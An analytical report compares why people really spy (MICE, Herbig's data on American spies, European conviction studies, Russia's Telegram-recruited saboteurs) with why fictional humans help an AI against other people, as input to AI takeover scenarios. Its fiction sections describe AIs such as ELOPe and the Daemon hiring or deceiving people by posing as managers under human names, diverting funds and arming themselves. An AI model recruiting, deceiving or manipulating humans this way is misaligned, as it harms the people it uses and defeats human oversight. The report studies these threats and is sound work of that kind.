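# Money, ideology, coercion and ego: why people help an AI in fiction, compared with why people really spy

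## The four motives and the people they are applied to

MICE is a mnemonic for four motives that lead people to spy: money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego (or excitement). Intelligence officers learn it to help them recruit spies, and after an arrest, writers on espionage use it to explain why someone betrayed an employer or a country. The same motives can also help classify a familiar character in science fiction, the human who helps an artificial intelligence against other humans.

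In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer, Caleb, comes to his employer's house to test a humanoid AI, Ava, and secretly changes the security system so that she can get out. The film leaves open whether he does it because he loves her, pities her, enjoys being the one she confides in, or believes that nobody has the right to lock her up.

Do people like Caleb help an AI for the same reasons that real spies, hired saboteurs and disloyal employees act? This matters in practice because some takeover scenarios, which are written accounts of how an AI might gain control against human wishes, need people to act for the AI. Readers may judge who would agree to that, and why, based more on films than on court records.

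### How officers recruit an agent

Here, as in the intelligence trade, an "agent" is a person whom an officer recruits to obtain secrets or carry out covert activities, the definition used in Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013). Marc Polymeropoulos, who worked at the CIA for 26 years, complains in Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* that Hollywood regularly confuses agents with officers. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime forerunner, often used "agent" for both. An AI system that acts is always called an "AI agent" here.

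Burkett divides the work into six steps. An officer first spots people who could supply something that analysts or policymakers want, then assesses whether each person has the right job and access, and what they lack, fear or believe. In the third step, the officer develops the relationship, partly to learn more and partly to see how the person responds to a small first request, such as Burkett's classic example of an internal telephone directory. The Christian Science Monitor's *In FBI-KGB spy war, prevention is the key* reports experts' description of the Soviet version of this stage, in which a growing friendship leads to a request for a harmless document as a favour, with money offered in return, and then to requests for less and less harmless ones. In the fourth step, recruitment, the officer asks for a commitment. The officer then handles the agent through training, tasks, meetings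 and debriefings, and finally passes the agent on to a colleague or ends the contact.

Many spies are walk-ins, who approach a foreign service unasked and in effect recruit themselves, as Petkus (2010) remarks in *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations*. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who feared bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 to sell information for $50,000, intending to do it only once. Burkett recounts what followed, drawing on the memoir of Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy. Cherkashin paid Ames, made no threats, and told him that the KGB could protect him only if it knew which of its own people might inform the CIA about him. Ames had come for money, but after this conversation about his safety he took out a notepad and wrote down virtually every source the CIA had in the Soviet Union.

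Cherkashin was by then acting as a handler. The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* defines a handler as the case officer who manages an agent. A broader definition suits fiction better: a handler is whoever directs, pays and reassures an agent after recruitment, including a criminal, an anonymous online account or an AI. The principal is the party whose aims the help ultimately serves, which in Ames's case was the Soviet state. An agent can know who the principal is and still care mainly about the handler. One agent told Polymeropoulos that he knew whom he worked for, "but really I am spying for you, not the US government".

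An agent can also be wrong about who they are working for. In a false-flag recruitment, the handler pretends to act for somebody else. Petkus notes that the KGB recruited people who believed they were helping Israel. He thinks the deception is worst when the agent acts out of belief, because the information may go to enemies of the cause the agent meant to help. An AI that hires a courier by email under a human name is also using a false flag.

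An insider is a person who misuses access that an employer has given them. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) discusses government insiders, who hold a security clearance and a position of trust and then betray that trust. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also applies MICE to company employees, including those whom a competitor recruits.

### What each letter covers

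The money motive covers both greed and need. Charney and Irvin put a spy who wants to be rich in the same class as one who has to pay for a relative's medical treatment or a child's education, so long as the spy has concluded that espionage is the best or only way to get the money. Burkett also includes what money stands for, such as security or escape from a bad place. Accepting payment does not prove that money is the motive. Petkus points out that many agents take money though they are driven mainly by anger at a system that has hurt their pride.

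Charney and Irvin define ideology as a shared set of beliefs about how the world is or ought to be. The agent need not share the principal's beliefs. Heinz Felfe, who had been a staunch Nazi, spied for the KGB from inside West German intelligence. According to Petkus, his recruiters appealed to his hatred of the Americans and the British, who had firebombed his home town of Dresden. Charney and Irvin also warn that a spy may take up an ideology only to rationalise an act that had another cause.

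The C stands for coercion in some versions and compromise in others. Coercion is the threat to harm someone unless they help. Compromise is the discreditable thing that makes such a threat possible, whether the recruiter found it or staged it. The standard example is an affair, but Petkus gives more unusual ones. The Soviet secret police recruited informers over thefts as small as fence wood, which people had burned for warmth during the siege of Leningrad, and the FBI used a Russian diplomat's illegal vodka dealings as leverage. Burkett describes a further form, in which a person has made a mistake and comes to believe that only the foreign intelligence service can save them from punishment. A motive belongs under C if, as in all these cases, the person helps in order to escape harm. A seduction therefore counts only if the person helps because they fear exposure. If they help out of affection,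 the motive is attachment, which has no letter of its own and means affection for, dependence on or a wish to please a particular person or AI.

Ego is the most loosely defined of the four motives. Polymeropoulos describes an agent who wants to feel important, perhaps because they get no recognition in their regular job. According to Charney and Irvin, Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979, took ego to mean a desire for challenge, adventure and excitement. Burkett thinks the excitement is fleeting, if it exists at all, and he also counts revenge as ego, giving the example of a military officer whose superiors passed him over because he would not play politics. Charney and Irvin observe that everything in MICE except coercion could count as ego, since money and belief are also ways for people to express themselves.

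A broad definition of ego would cover too many motives to be useful for comparison, so this report limits it to the wish for recognition, for a sense of importance or superiority, or for a thrill. It counts resentment at treatment by an employer or comrades separately, as grievance.

### Where the mnemonic came from

Nobody has established who coined MICE. Charney and Irvin believe it first appeared in Levchenko's memoir, *On the Wrong Side* (1988). Petkus calls the origin uncertain and cites Leo D. Carl's *CIA Insider's Dictionary* (1996), which lists MICE as a former KGB acronym. According to The Conversation's *How ordinary people are convinced to become spies*, Levchenko described it as an American mnemonic. ChinaFile credits the FBI.

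The memoir was not the acronym's first appearance. Three years earlier, in NBC Nightly News' *Why Do People Become Spies* (1985), the reporter John Dancy told viewers that American counterintelligence "had always used" it. "Always" is Dancy's word, and it does not establish when the term began. Levchenko appears in the same report, so he may still be connected to the term. The KGB seems less likely to have coined it, because the four initials spell a word in English but not in Russian.

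OSS instructors gave their recruiters a list of advice that ended, in capitals, with an order not to try to buy people. Burkett writes that this rule lost much of its force during the Cold War, and that the average CIA case officer of his own day, if asked why people spy, would name the four MICE motives and think of money first. He wants to replace MICE with RASCLS, six principles of persuasion from social psychology.

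### A lever for the recruiter, an explanation for everyone else

Jonna Mendez, a former CIA officer, explained MICE to The World (2016) as a list of points of leverage for turning a citizen into an informer, which is what it was made for. An officer assessing an embassy clerk needs something that will work on that clerk, and can find out by trying. If an offer of money fails, the officer can try flattery, or both together; Polymeropoulos says that usually more than one letter applied to an operation. It doesn't matter to the officer that other clerks with the same debts would have reported the approach.

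Debt cannot be the whole reason a clerk spied if most clerks in debt stay loyal. Charney and Irvin object that the four categories are too general, that they come from common sense rather than research, and that people who use them are tempted to make the behaviour fit. Their examples of the result are "Ames was greedy" and, of the FBI agent Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow, "Hanssen was arrogant". Levchenko made a similar point from the recruiter's side when he told Dancy of NBC that there was no profile of a typical spy, because if there were, counterintelligence would be very easy.

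Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, spied for the United States and Britain in the early 1960s, and his motives can be read in two very different ways. Burkett lists him among the agents who said they spied for ideology. Petkus notes that Penkovsky asked his handlers for a general's commission in the US Army and a photograph of himself in American uniform. His father's service in the White Russian army had also blocked his career. Petkus suspects that Penkovsky acted out of injured pride and gave ideology as a more palatable reason. Both readings could be right, and his handlers never had to choose between them.

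Researchers who start from known spies instead of possible recruits arrive at different categories. Taylor and Snow found that nearly all the motives in their American cases fell into four groups: money, ideology, ingratiation and disgruntlement. Coercion and ego, the other two motives on the recruiter's list, are not among them.

An AI in a story plays the recruiter's role, so it makes sense to ask which motive it appealed to. But a comparison with real spies also has to ask why this particular person gave in, because that is what researchers have tried to find out about convicted spies.

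### Who counts as a collaborator

A collaborator is a human whose acts advance the aims of an AI against the interests of other people, knowingly or not. The term is used here without the blame it acquired in wartime occupations, so it includes someone who frees a mistreated machine from its owner. It does not include someone who uses an AI system for ordinary office work, because that does not harm anyone else's interests. An unwitting helper is a collaborator who does not know that they are helping an AI, or does not know what the help is for.

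The definition excludes people under mind control, since they have no motive to classify. In *The Matrix* (1999), for example, hostile programs take over the bodies of people wired into a simulated world, who have no choice in the matter. The definition also excludes machines that pose as people. In the television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2004–2009), it covers the scientist Gaius Baltar but not the humanoid machine who poses as his human lover.

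People who build an AI are harder to classify. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the engineer Miles Dyson does the research that will lead to Skynet, an AI that goes on to attack humanity. Time travel complicates the order of events, because Dyson works from a chip out of a machine that Skynet sent back from the future. But Skynet does not yet exist in his time, nobody recruits him for it, and he helps to destroy the work once he learns where it leads. He and other makers whose work came before the AI acted therefore do not count as collaborators, though a maker who goes on serving an AI after it has begun to act against people does.

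### Three questions for each character

The coding asks the same things of every character: what made them start, what kept them helping, and did they know whom they served?

Why people start spying and why they continue are separate questions, as Ames's afternoon with Cherkashin suggests. Revenge or a stroked ego may be enough to begin with, but Burkett doubts that either will keep an agent spying for decades. Polymeropoulos writes that agents quite often have second thoughts about continuing when the officer who recruited them moves on, even though the service, the pay and the cause haven't changed.

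People may know only partly whom they are working for, so a plain yes or no would misdescribe some of them. Russian intelligence officers speak of a "confidential contact", whom New Lines Magazine's *You Don't Have to Be Recruited to Work for Russian Intelligence* places somewhere between a civilian and an agent. The magazine's example is a journalist who does not realise how long the Russians have been vetting and cultivating her. A fictional character who suspects something odd about an employer but prefers not to ask is in a similar position.

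The primary motive is the inducement without which the character would not have helped. Ames probably would not have entered the embassy if he hadn't needed cash, so his primary motive is money, even though money does not explain why he handed over the list of names. The motive is mixed if two inducements were both necessary, or if either might have been enough alone.

Some stories more or less contain the test, because a character refuses, receives an offer or a threat, and then agrees. In most, the coder has to infer the motive from what the character says and does. The codings are interpretations made for this comparison, and another viewer could reasonably dispute many of them. The evidence on real spies has a different weakness, since much of it comes from people who, like Penkovsky, had reason to favor a particular account of themselves.

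## What the records of convicted spies show

The US Department of Defense set up the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center after the 1985 capture of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had been betraying secrets for 20 years. Its researchers keep a database of American spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) analysed the 209 people in it, who began spying between 1947 and 2015. Most were convicted, but the database also includes people who defected, killed themselves before trial or received immunity, as long as there was clear evidence against them.

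The coders worked mainly from newspapers, biographies and published case histories, and looked for missing information in federal investigative files. Herbig sorts the 209 people by the year they began to spy, because she assumes that when and where people live affects their choice to spy. Sixty-eight began between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s, and 67 between 1990 and 2015.

For each person, the coders recorded one or more of seven motives and ranked them if there were several. A motive is strong if it is the only one or the main one. Money and coercion mean much the same as in MICE. Divided loyalties replaces ideology, and means a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts before the United States. It covers communists and supporters of terrorist groups, as well as people who feel attached to a foreign state. Ego is split into thrills and recognition. Recognition is a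 wish for reward or for the satisfaction of acting as an expert to somebody powerful. The last two motives are disgruntlement, called grievance here, and ingratiation, an effort to win the favour of a relative, friend or handler. Ingratiation is the closest of the seven to attachment.

Ranking a person's motives takes a lot of judgement. Tai Shen Kuo, a furniture importer in Louisiana who spied for China, befriended Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon. A hidden FBI camera filmed Kuo in a rental car putting a bundle of banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket to pay for a classified report. Kuo had also taken him to Las Vegas, paid for his gambling there, and promised him a partnership in a defence consultancy. Bergersen denied in court that he had done it for money and blamed alcohol and gambling. Herbig still ranks money first, followed by ingratiation with a generous friend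 and the recognition he expected from the new job, though another coder could have put the job first. She thinks the recognition may have mattered as much as the friendship.

### The main motive in 209 cases

The table gives the number of people with each strong motive, with Herbig's percentages in brackets. The last column adds up the three periods.

| Strong motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74) | 1990–2015 (67) | All (209) |
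|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (63%) | 25 (37%) | 102 (49%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (35%) | 52 (25%) |
| Grievance | 12 (17%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) | 27 (13%) |
| Ingratiation | 5 (7%) | 7 (9%) | 7 (10%) | 19 (9%) |
| Coercion | 5 (7%) | 0 | 0 | 5 (2%) |
| Thrills | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 0 | 2 (1%) |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 2 (1%) |

Money was the most common main motive in every period. It peaked in the 1980s, in large part because of young enlisted servicemen who tried to sell secrets and mostly failed. Since 1990, money has been the main motive for 25 people and divided loyalties for 24, so classifying one case differently could change which is more common.

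Money and divided loyalties account for 154 of the 209 people, or 74 per cent. Coercion, thrills and recognition, which make up the C and the E of MICE, account for nine. The other 46, or 22 per cent, acted mainly out of grievance or to please someone, and MICE has no letter for either motive. Burkett's broader definition of ego would include the 27 aggrieved spies.

The first four rows of the table match Taylor and Snow's four groups and cover 200 of the 209 people. This is weaker support for those groups than it looks, because the two studies must include many of the same spies.

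### Counting people instead of motives

Most recent spies had more than one motive. In the first cohort, 44 of the 68 people had only one known motive, compared with 22 of 67 since 1990. Herbig therefore counts secondary motives as well as main ones. Her coders found 100 motives in total in the first cohort, 129 in the second and 134 in the third.

Herbig divides each count by the total number of motives, which makes money 28 per cent in the recent cohort. Her summary describes money as a motive "for 28%", which a reader could easily take to mean 28 per cent of the spies, but it means that money was 37 of the 134 motives. Since a person can have the money motive only once, those 37 motives belong to 37 of the cohort's 67 people, or 55 per cent. A separate count in Herbig's study confirms this method, showing that 30 people in the recent cohort, or 45 per cent, had a motive of divided loyalties.

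The next table repeats the calculation for every motive. The percentages in the three period columns add up to more than 100 because many people had several motives.

| Motive of any strength | 1947–1979, people | 1980–1989, people | 1990–2015, people | 1990–2015, Herbig's share of motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41 (60%) | 58 (78%) | 37 (55%) | 28% |
| Divided loyalties | 17 (25%) | 18 (24%) | 30 (45%) | 22% |
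| Ingratiation | 6 (9%) | 12 (16%) | 22 (33%) | 16% |
| Grievance | 17 (25%) | 22 (30%) | 20 (30%) | 15% |
| Recognition | 2 (3%) | 7 (9%) | 18 (27%) | 13% |
| Thrills | 10 (15%) | 10 (14%) | 5 (7%) | 4% |
| Coercion | 7 (10%) | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) | 2% |

Only one person since 1990 spied mainly for recognition, but it played some part for 18, more than a quarter of the cohort. Ingratiation was the main motive for seven and played some part for 22. Both seem to occur mostly alongside other motives, as they did for Bergersen.

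The average number of motives recorded per person rose from about 1.5 in the first cohort to 2 in the third, but mixed motives may not really have become more common. Recent spies may have more complicated reasons, or reporters and prosecutors may have published more about them. An early Cold War spy known only from a few newspaper stories would tend to be recorded as having one motive, usually the most obvious one.

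Coercion is rare however one counts it, but its share is not directly comparable with those of the other motives, because most of these people volunteered. Nobody can flatter, bribe or threaten a volunteer before meeting them. Since 1990, 39 of the 66 people for whom this is known volunteered and 27 were recruited, 16 of them by a foreign intelligence service, eight by friends and three by relatives. If every coerced spy was a recruit, which seems likely, coercion played a part for seven of the 33 recruits in the first cohort (21 per cent) and two of the 27 in each later cohort (7 per cent). Recruits are also the better comparison for stories in which an AI approaches a human first.

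### Spies who wanted money and did not get it

According to Herbig, 68 per cent of the spies who started after 1990 and whose payment is known (34 of 50) received no money, which seems hard to reconcile with money as the most common motive. Payment is unknown for another 17. The unpaid share of all 67 would be 51 per cent if all 17 were paid and 76 per cent if none were.

Motive and payment differ mainly because many spies never made a sale. Across the three cohorts, 94 people are known to have received no payment. The authorities intercepted 46 of them before they could pass any information, and another 24 acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not ask for money.

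The gap between wanting money and receiving it is clearest in the 1980s cohort. Money was a motive for 58 people, but only 27 people in the cohort are known to have been paid, and it is unknown whether six others were. Even if all six were paid, and every paid spy wanted the money, at least 25 people spied or tried to spy for money and got none. The same calculation for the recent cohort gives at least four, so an unpaid spy is not necessarily an idealist.

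Most of those who succeeded did not become rich either. Of the 16 people since 1990 who are known to have been paid, three received more than $100,000 and none received $1 million, as Walker and Aldrich Ames both had in earlier decades. Ames told an interviewer, in remarks Herbig quotes at second hand, that he had wanted the money less for what it could buy than for "what it said about me", which was that he was not a failure. A coder would still reasonably classify his motive as money, but ego was evidently part of it.

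The payment figures also change as new cases are added. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) used a database of 173 people and found that 80 per cent of those who had started spying after 1990 were unpaid. Nine years later, with 36 more spies in the database, the figure was 68 per cent.

### Seventy convictions in Europe

In 2026, the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) published a study of 70 people convicted of espionage in 20 European countries between 2008 and 2024. According to the news site Nordic Defence Sector, the researchers used open sources and interviewed prosecutors and journalists. Russia was behind 47 of the cases and China behind six.

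Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that the motives fitted MICE and that more than half of the 70 received money. An unsigned summary of the study by Breached.company puts the number at 41 (59 per cent). Miloșan's *Rușii, campioni ai spionajului în Europa* (2026), a Romanian account of the study, reports that about a fifth had family ties to the recruiting state or identified with it, and that coercion, blackmail and personal resentment were in decline. Recruiters still coerce some people, often with threats, but according to Nordic Defence Sector, the researchers found no case of a recruiter blackmailing someone over drink or drugs.

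Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar whom Science Norway interviewed about the study, thinks money and the thrill of being involved matter most in recruitment. He also thinks that recruiters are good at making people feel valued, and that ideology matters less because Russia has less political appeal. Thrills appear in only five of the 67 recent cases in the American data, which is little support for their importance. But Røseth is describing what recruiters appeal to, which may differ from why people spy.

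The European figure of 59 per cent counts people who received money, whatever their motive, so it should be compared with the American payment figures. Of the 70 Europeans, 41 were paid, compared with 16 of the 50 recent Americans whose payment status is known. The gap may reflect the kinds of cases counted rather than a stronger desire for money among Europeans. More than a quarter of the recent American cohort never passed any information, and seven others leaked secrets to the press or public instead of selling them. The European cases also include "single-use" spies hired for one task. Forsal.pl's *Kim są i jak działają obcy szpiedzy w Europie* reports that these spies mostly work for money.

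An earlier FOI study by Michael Jonsson and Jakob Gustafsson covered 62 infiltrators and insiders in cases between 2010 and 2021, 42 of whom had been convicted. Jonsson called them the tip of an iceberg in the announcement by FOI (2022). The new study covers only convictions but includes many outsiders, and insiders with a security clearance make up a little under half, according to Breached.company. This change of scope alone could explain a higher share of paid spies in the new study.

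Motives also vary within Europe. The Baltic states account for 32 of the 70 cases, with 19 convictions in Estonia, seven in Lithuania and six in Latvia. Breached.company describes spies there as often drawn by cultural ties to Russia, and those in western Europe as more interested in money or unhappy at work. If Germany or France convicted spies at the Estonian rate, money would probably account for a larger share of the cases and loyalty a smaller one.

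Estonia is unlikely to have so many more spies than its larger neighbours. Fitzwilliam (2024) writes in *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin's spies* that the Baltic states and Finland counter Russian espionage boldly while other countries are more reticent. Even in Estonia, Viacheslav Morozov, a professor of political theory, spied for Moscow for 14 years. Only four of the 70 are women, and Forsal.pl reports that the Swedish researchers also do not know whether few women spy or the authorities are bad at finding them.

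### How spies get into the record

People who have just been caught spying have good reason to make their motives sound better than they were. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an American arsenal, let an Israeli handler photograph about 150 classified documents between 1979 and 1985. He told the judge he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States. Herbig found that many offenders described what they did as helping a country, a lover or a journalist, which she remarks is more comfortable than seeing it as betrayal.

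Offenders' own accounts will tend to exaggerate divided loyalties, ingratiation (such as helping a friend in need), grievance against an employer and coercion, because these make better explanations in court than money, recognition or thrills. Herbig prefers evidence from the time of the crime, such as the letters that the FBI agent Robert Hanssen sent his Russian handlers, but for some spies the only evidence is their later justification.

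Having to infer motives from court files and press reports has almost the opposite effect. It favours money and divided loyalties, because payments may appear in bank records or on film, and foreign relatives and trips abroad are also easy to document. Grievance is fairly visible too, since colleagues often know who resents the boss. A private threat, a wish to feel important or the pleasure of a double life may leave no trace, so coders probably miss coercion, recognition and thrills more often than they record them wrongly. They will also miss ingratiation unless letters showing it have survived.

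American prosecutors have also widened the definition of who counts as a spy. Herbig defines classic espionage as passing controlled national security information to a foreign government. People who did this made up 94 and 95 per cent of the first two cohorts but 78 per cent of the third. Of the 15 people in the third cohort who did not fit the definition, 11 had acted as unregistered agents of a foreign government, a charge that requires less proof of intent, and four had broken export-control laws. The third cohort includes John Reece Roth, a 72-year-old emeritus professor of physics who let two foreign graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work on a drone project for the US Air Force.

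Herbig gives this widening as one reason for the growth of divided loyalties, together with easier contact across borders and more people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs. The widening alone could account for nearly all of the growth. Suppose that all 11 foreign agents acted mainly from divided loyalties and that none of the four exporters did. Without these 15 people, divided loyalties would be the strong motive of 13 out of 52, or 25 per cent, which is close to the 22 per cent of the early Cold War. That assumption is deliberately extreme, but the rise from 18 to 35 per cent is still poor evidence that Americans have become less loyal.

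The seven leakers, who remain among the 52, affect the figures for other motives. Herbig describes John Kiriakou, who gave journalists the names of CIA officers, as a man who enjoyed acting as an expert source and got carried away. Cases like his raise the figures for recognition and ingratiation. Leakers lower the share for money, because they aren't selling anything, and slightly lower the share for coercion, because nobody threatened them. They could raise or lower the share for grievance, since some are angry with their employer and others are not.

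The American record probably overstates how often people spy for money, because it includes only spies who were found out, and those who want money are more likely to be. A person who wants money has to find a buyer, and the FBI watches the embassies where buyers work. At least ten people in the recent cohort handed over information in hotel rooms, where the FBI often sets up stings. Those who are paid may also attract attention by spending more than they earn.

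Spies who act from belief and take no money are harder to catch. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades without pay, and Kadish had been retired for 18 years when the FBI came to his door. Herbig calls it heartening that the share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37 per cent in the first cohort to 18 per cent in the third. Some of that fall may not be real, because a careful spy who began in 2005 could easily still have been spying when she wrote. In the United States, the difficulty of catching such spies probably makes divided loyalties look too rare, while the wider legal categories make them look too common. In Europe, detection has the reverse effect because the Baltic services pursue spies energetically.

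The arrest of one spy often exposes others. The FBI arrested Kuo at the home of his friend James Fondren, who had been writing him reports based on classified material, and only then began to investigate Fondren. Spouses and lovers are discovered in the same way. Few of them would have attracted suspicion alone, so the records probably overstate how common ingratiation is as a motive. They may also somewhat overstate grievance and the desire for recognition, because an openly resentful employee is an obvious suspect and someone who wants acknowledgement will find it hard to keep quiet. People who spied for thrills could be either reckless or unusually careful, and it is unclear which kind gets caught more.

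Arrest records are more likely to understate coercion than any other motive, because a person under threat has a reason to look for a way out. *Uniklé zprávy odhalily děsivou taktiku ruské FSB* (Vávra, 2026) uses messages leaked to Politico to describe the case of Ivan, a 21-year-old computing student. Officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, stopped him at a Moscow airport and told him to inform on former friends in an opposition movement or face a charge that could mean 15 years in prison. He agreed, then told one of the people he was supposed to report on. The opposition gave him trivial or misleading information to pass on while he prepared to leave, and early in 2025 he reached Spain and applied for asylum. He is unlikely ever to appear in a study of convicted spies. We can't tell from his case how many others like him there are, and an official with a career and a family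 to protect might find it much harder to run.

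## Money, and helpers who do not know whom they serve

Money was the main motive for about half of convicted American spies, and someone who sells secrets normally knows that the buyer has no right to them. But in fiction, many of the people who help an AI for money don't know they are doing anything illicit. They get an email or a message, do a job and collect their pay without being told what the job was for.

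The money motive covers both need and greed, and someone like Ames, who began spying because he feared bankruptcy, can move from need to greed. The difference matters to a recruiter because people in need will accept less money, but a researcher classifying motives from a court file alone often can't tell need from greed.

Ordinary wages for work with a hidden purpose are harder to classify. Suppose an AI poses as a facilities manager by email and hires an electrician, at the usual rate, to wire a room full of servers. The test used here looks for the inducement without which a person would not have helped. The electrician would not have come without pay, so the motive is money. But the same is true of every electrician on every job. Pay explains why this one wired the room, but it is not a sign of loyalty to the AI, because the electrician has none.

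A useful test is whether the helper would continue for the same pay after learning the truth. Ames knew the truth and carried on, but the electrician would probably stop work and call someone. If so, the AI got the electrician's help by deception, which MICE does not cover. Its four motives are all reasons for agreeing to something, and the electrician never agreed to help an AI.

The codings below therefore separate ordinary wages from the money motive. A helper falls under wages if the work looked lawful and the pay looked normal for it. Someone who takes 5,000 euros to burn down a warehouse has a money motive, even without knowing who wants it burned, because they agreed to do harm for the pay. A coder has to ask both whether the helper knew who the principal was and whether the helper knew the task was harmful.

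### Paid helpers in three stories

In William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011), a large internet company is developing ELOPe, a program that rewrites people's emails to make them more persuasive. The project is close to cancellation, so its designer, David Ryan, hides an instruction in the software to keep the project going. ELOPe then starts sending its own messages under other people's names. It obtains servers and programmers, diverts company funds, moves employees to new posts and arms itself.

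The staff and contractors who carry out these instructions think the messages come from colleagues and managers, and most of what they do would be normal if that were true. On this reading, they are unwitting helpers who work for their usual salaries and fees, and none of them has a motive for helping an AI. Ryan's team is slightly different, because its members are delighted by the extra servers and slow to ask where they came from. Ryan hid the instruction before ELOPe had done anything, so hiding it does not make him a collaborator.

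ELOPe uses a false flag, making its helpers think they are serving their own employer. It doesn't need to bribe them, because people in a company already follow instructions in a plausible email from a manager. Authority, one of the six principles in Burkett's RASCLS, describes these employees' motive better than money, ideology, coercion or ego.

Charles Mosely, in Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006), gets a much larger offer and knows much more about whom he serves. The Daemon is a program that a game designer wrote to recruit people to carry out his plans after his death. Mosely is a convict working in a prison call centre when a computer-generated voice on the line offers him a way out and a new life working for it. He knows he is dealing with a machine, but not what its maker intended. Brian Gragg, a hacker whom the Daemon also recruits, is driven more by ego.

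Mosely's motive could be classed as money, because he is in desperate need and accepts payment in kind, or as coercion, because he helps in order to escape harm. It is classed here as money, because the Daemon did not impose his sentence and he would be no worse off if he hung up. Another reader could fairly choose coercion, especially for the period after his release. The Daemon got him out of prison and could presumably send him back, and fear of that may keep him working after his gratitude fades.

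The third season of *Westworld* (2020) has the most businesslike arrangement of the three. An AI called Rehoboam predicts and steers people's lives, mostly without their knowledge. Caleb Nichols, an army veteran who is short of money, adds to his construction wages through RICO, an app that offers cash for crimes. He refuses "personals", the jobs that involve violence against people. Late in the season he discovers that before someone altered his memory, he took these jobs and hunted people whose behaviour Rehoboam could not predict. The system had used the app to set such people on one another.

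Caleb and the other RICO workers know that the jobs are criminal but not whom they serve, so their motive is coded as money, though Caleb probably acts from need rather than greed. He later sides with Dolores, a humanoid AI, for reasons other than pay, so that decision needs to be coded separately. His refusal of violent jobs shows that there are things he won't do for money, at least while he remembers who he is.

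### The low-level agents hired for Russia

The app in *Westworld* has a close counterpart in Europe. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian intelligence services have used untrained people, many hired through the messaging app Telegram, to set fires, deface monuments, photograph infrastructure and carry parcels. These people are usually called low-level or disposable agents.

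Two research organisations, GLOBSEC and the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), produced the first large count. They found 110 attacks and plots between January 2022 and July 2025, of which 89 succeeded and 21 failed, and identified 131 perpetrators (Vlasenko, 2025, *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe*). An ICCT update, *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), raised the totals to 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators. Of the 41 added incidents, 29 had happened before the summer of 2025 but came to light later, so the higher totals are not evidence that the campaign accelerated.

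In *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, Schuurman (2026) studied 145 people involved in sabotage, arson and similar acts. Most were men, typically in their mid-thirties, and Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were heavily overrepresented. This dataset and the previous one probably share many people, so their totals should not be added together.

About 95 per cent of the perpetrators in the ICCT data had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. The largest group had roots in the former Soviet Union, and many of its members were unemployed, in debt or doing manual work. Forty-four of the 172 perpetrators had a criminal record. Eleven were under 18, including some who had fled Ukraine alone and had no steady income. Around half of the perpetrators travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards, and most of these did it for a few hundred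 euros. Many of the perpetrators therefore seem to have acted more out of need than greed.

ICCT calls financial gain the most important motive and found a clear pro-Kremlin stance in only 26 people, or 15 per cent. By comparison, divided loyalties played some part for 45 per cent of recent American spies. The 26 are hard to classify because ICCT describes them as acting out of conviction but also describes everyone in the data, with one exception, as motivated by payment. Both can be true of someone who wanted to help Russia and expected several thousand euros for it. Under the rules used here, such a person's motive is mixed unless there is evidence that they would have acted without payment.

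RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the British defence institute that draws on a November 2025 workshop in Warsaw, gives an even higher figure. In it, a former Polish intelligence officer estimates that money was the main motive in about 95 per cent of recruitments in Poland. This is one person's estimate for one country, though it points the same way as the two larger counts. A summary in Euractiv's *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) says "Money, not ideology, recruits disposable agents" without that qualification.

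### From first message to payment

Recruiters find people by watching them, by advertising, or through friends and relatives. Euronews (2025) describes operatives who run public channels full of pro-Russian posts and conspiracy theories and note which users regularly respond. The advertisements can be quite open. For OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), investigative journalists answered one posted on a Telegram channel with 550,000 subscribers.

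The journalists invented a 26-year-old Estonian, Valeri Ivanov, who worked part-time as a land surveyor and wanted extra income. They gave him a family, hobbies, a social media profile and a fake identity document. He chose his language and country from preset menus and received an automatic welcome message inviting him to join in standing up to manipulative politicians. After that he seems to have dealt with a real person, although the account had "Bot" in its name.

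The recruiter then vetted Ivanov briefly, asking for his name, date of birth, location and proof of identity. He questioned him about his military service and whether he had ever killed anyone or committed a crime. He also asked if Ivanov was alone and was disappointed to hear that he was. Some participants in the RUSI workshop had made similar undercover approaches. The recruiters asked them for a passport copy or a few personal details but did not check these.

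The recruiter then listed several possible tasks and asked which Ivanov could handle. Before any paid work, he wanted Ivanov to practise with an incendiary weapon and send a video as a test. A test like this shows whether a recruit follows instructions. It also gives the recruiter a recording of a possible crime, which he could later use to pressure the recruit, though nobody threatened Ivanov.

Payment would come in cryptocurrency after a mission was complete. Ivanov brought up money repeatedly, while politics hardly came up beyond some anti-Western remarks. The recruiter finally told him to suggest his own targets, and the journalists ended the exchange. They showed the transcript to officials from five security agencies, four of whom said it closely resembled real cases. Nobody has linked this account to an attack, so it is evidence of how recruiters work but not of how often they succeed.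 Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security research centre, told OCCRP that the method, which he called "trash fishing", had a low success rate but cost very little.

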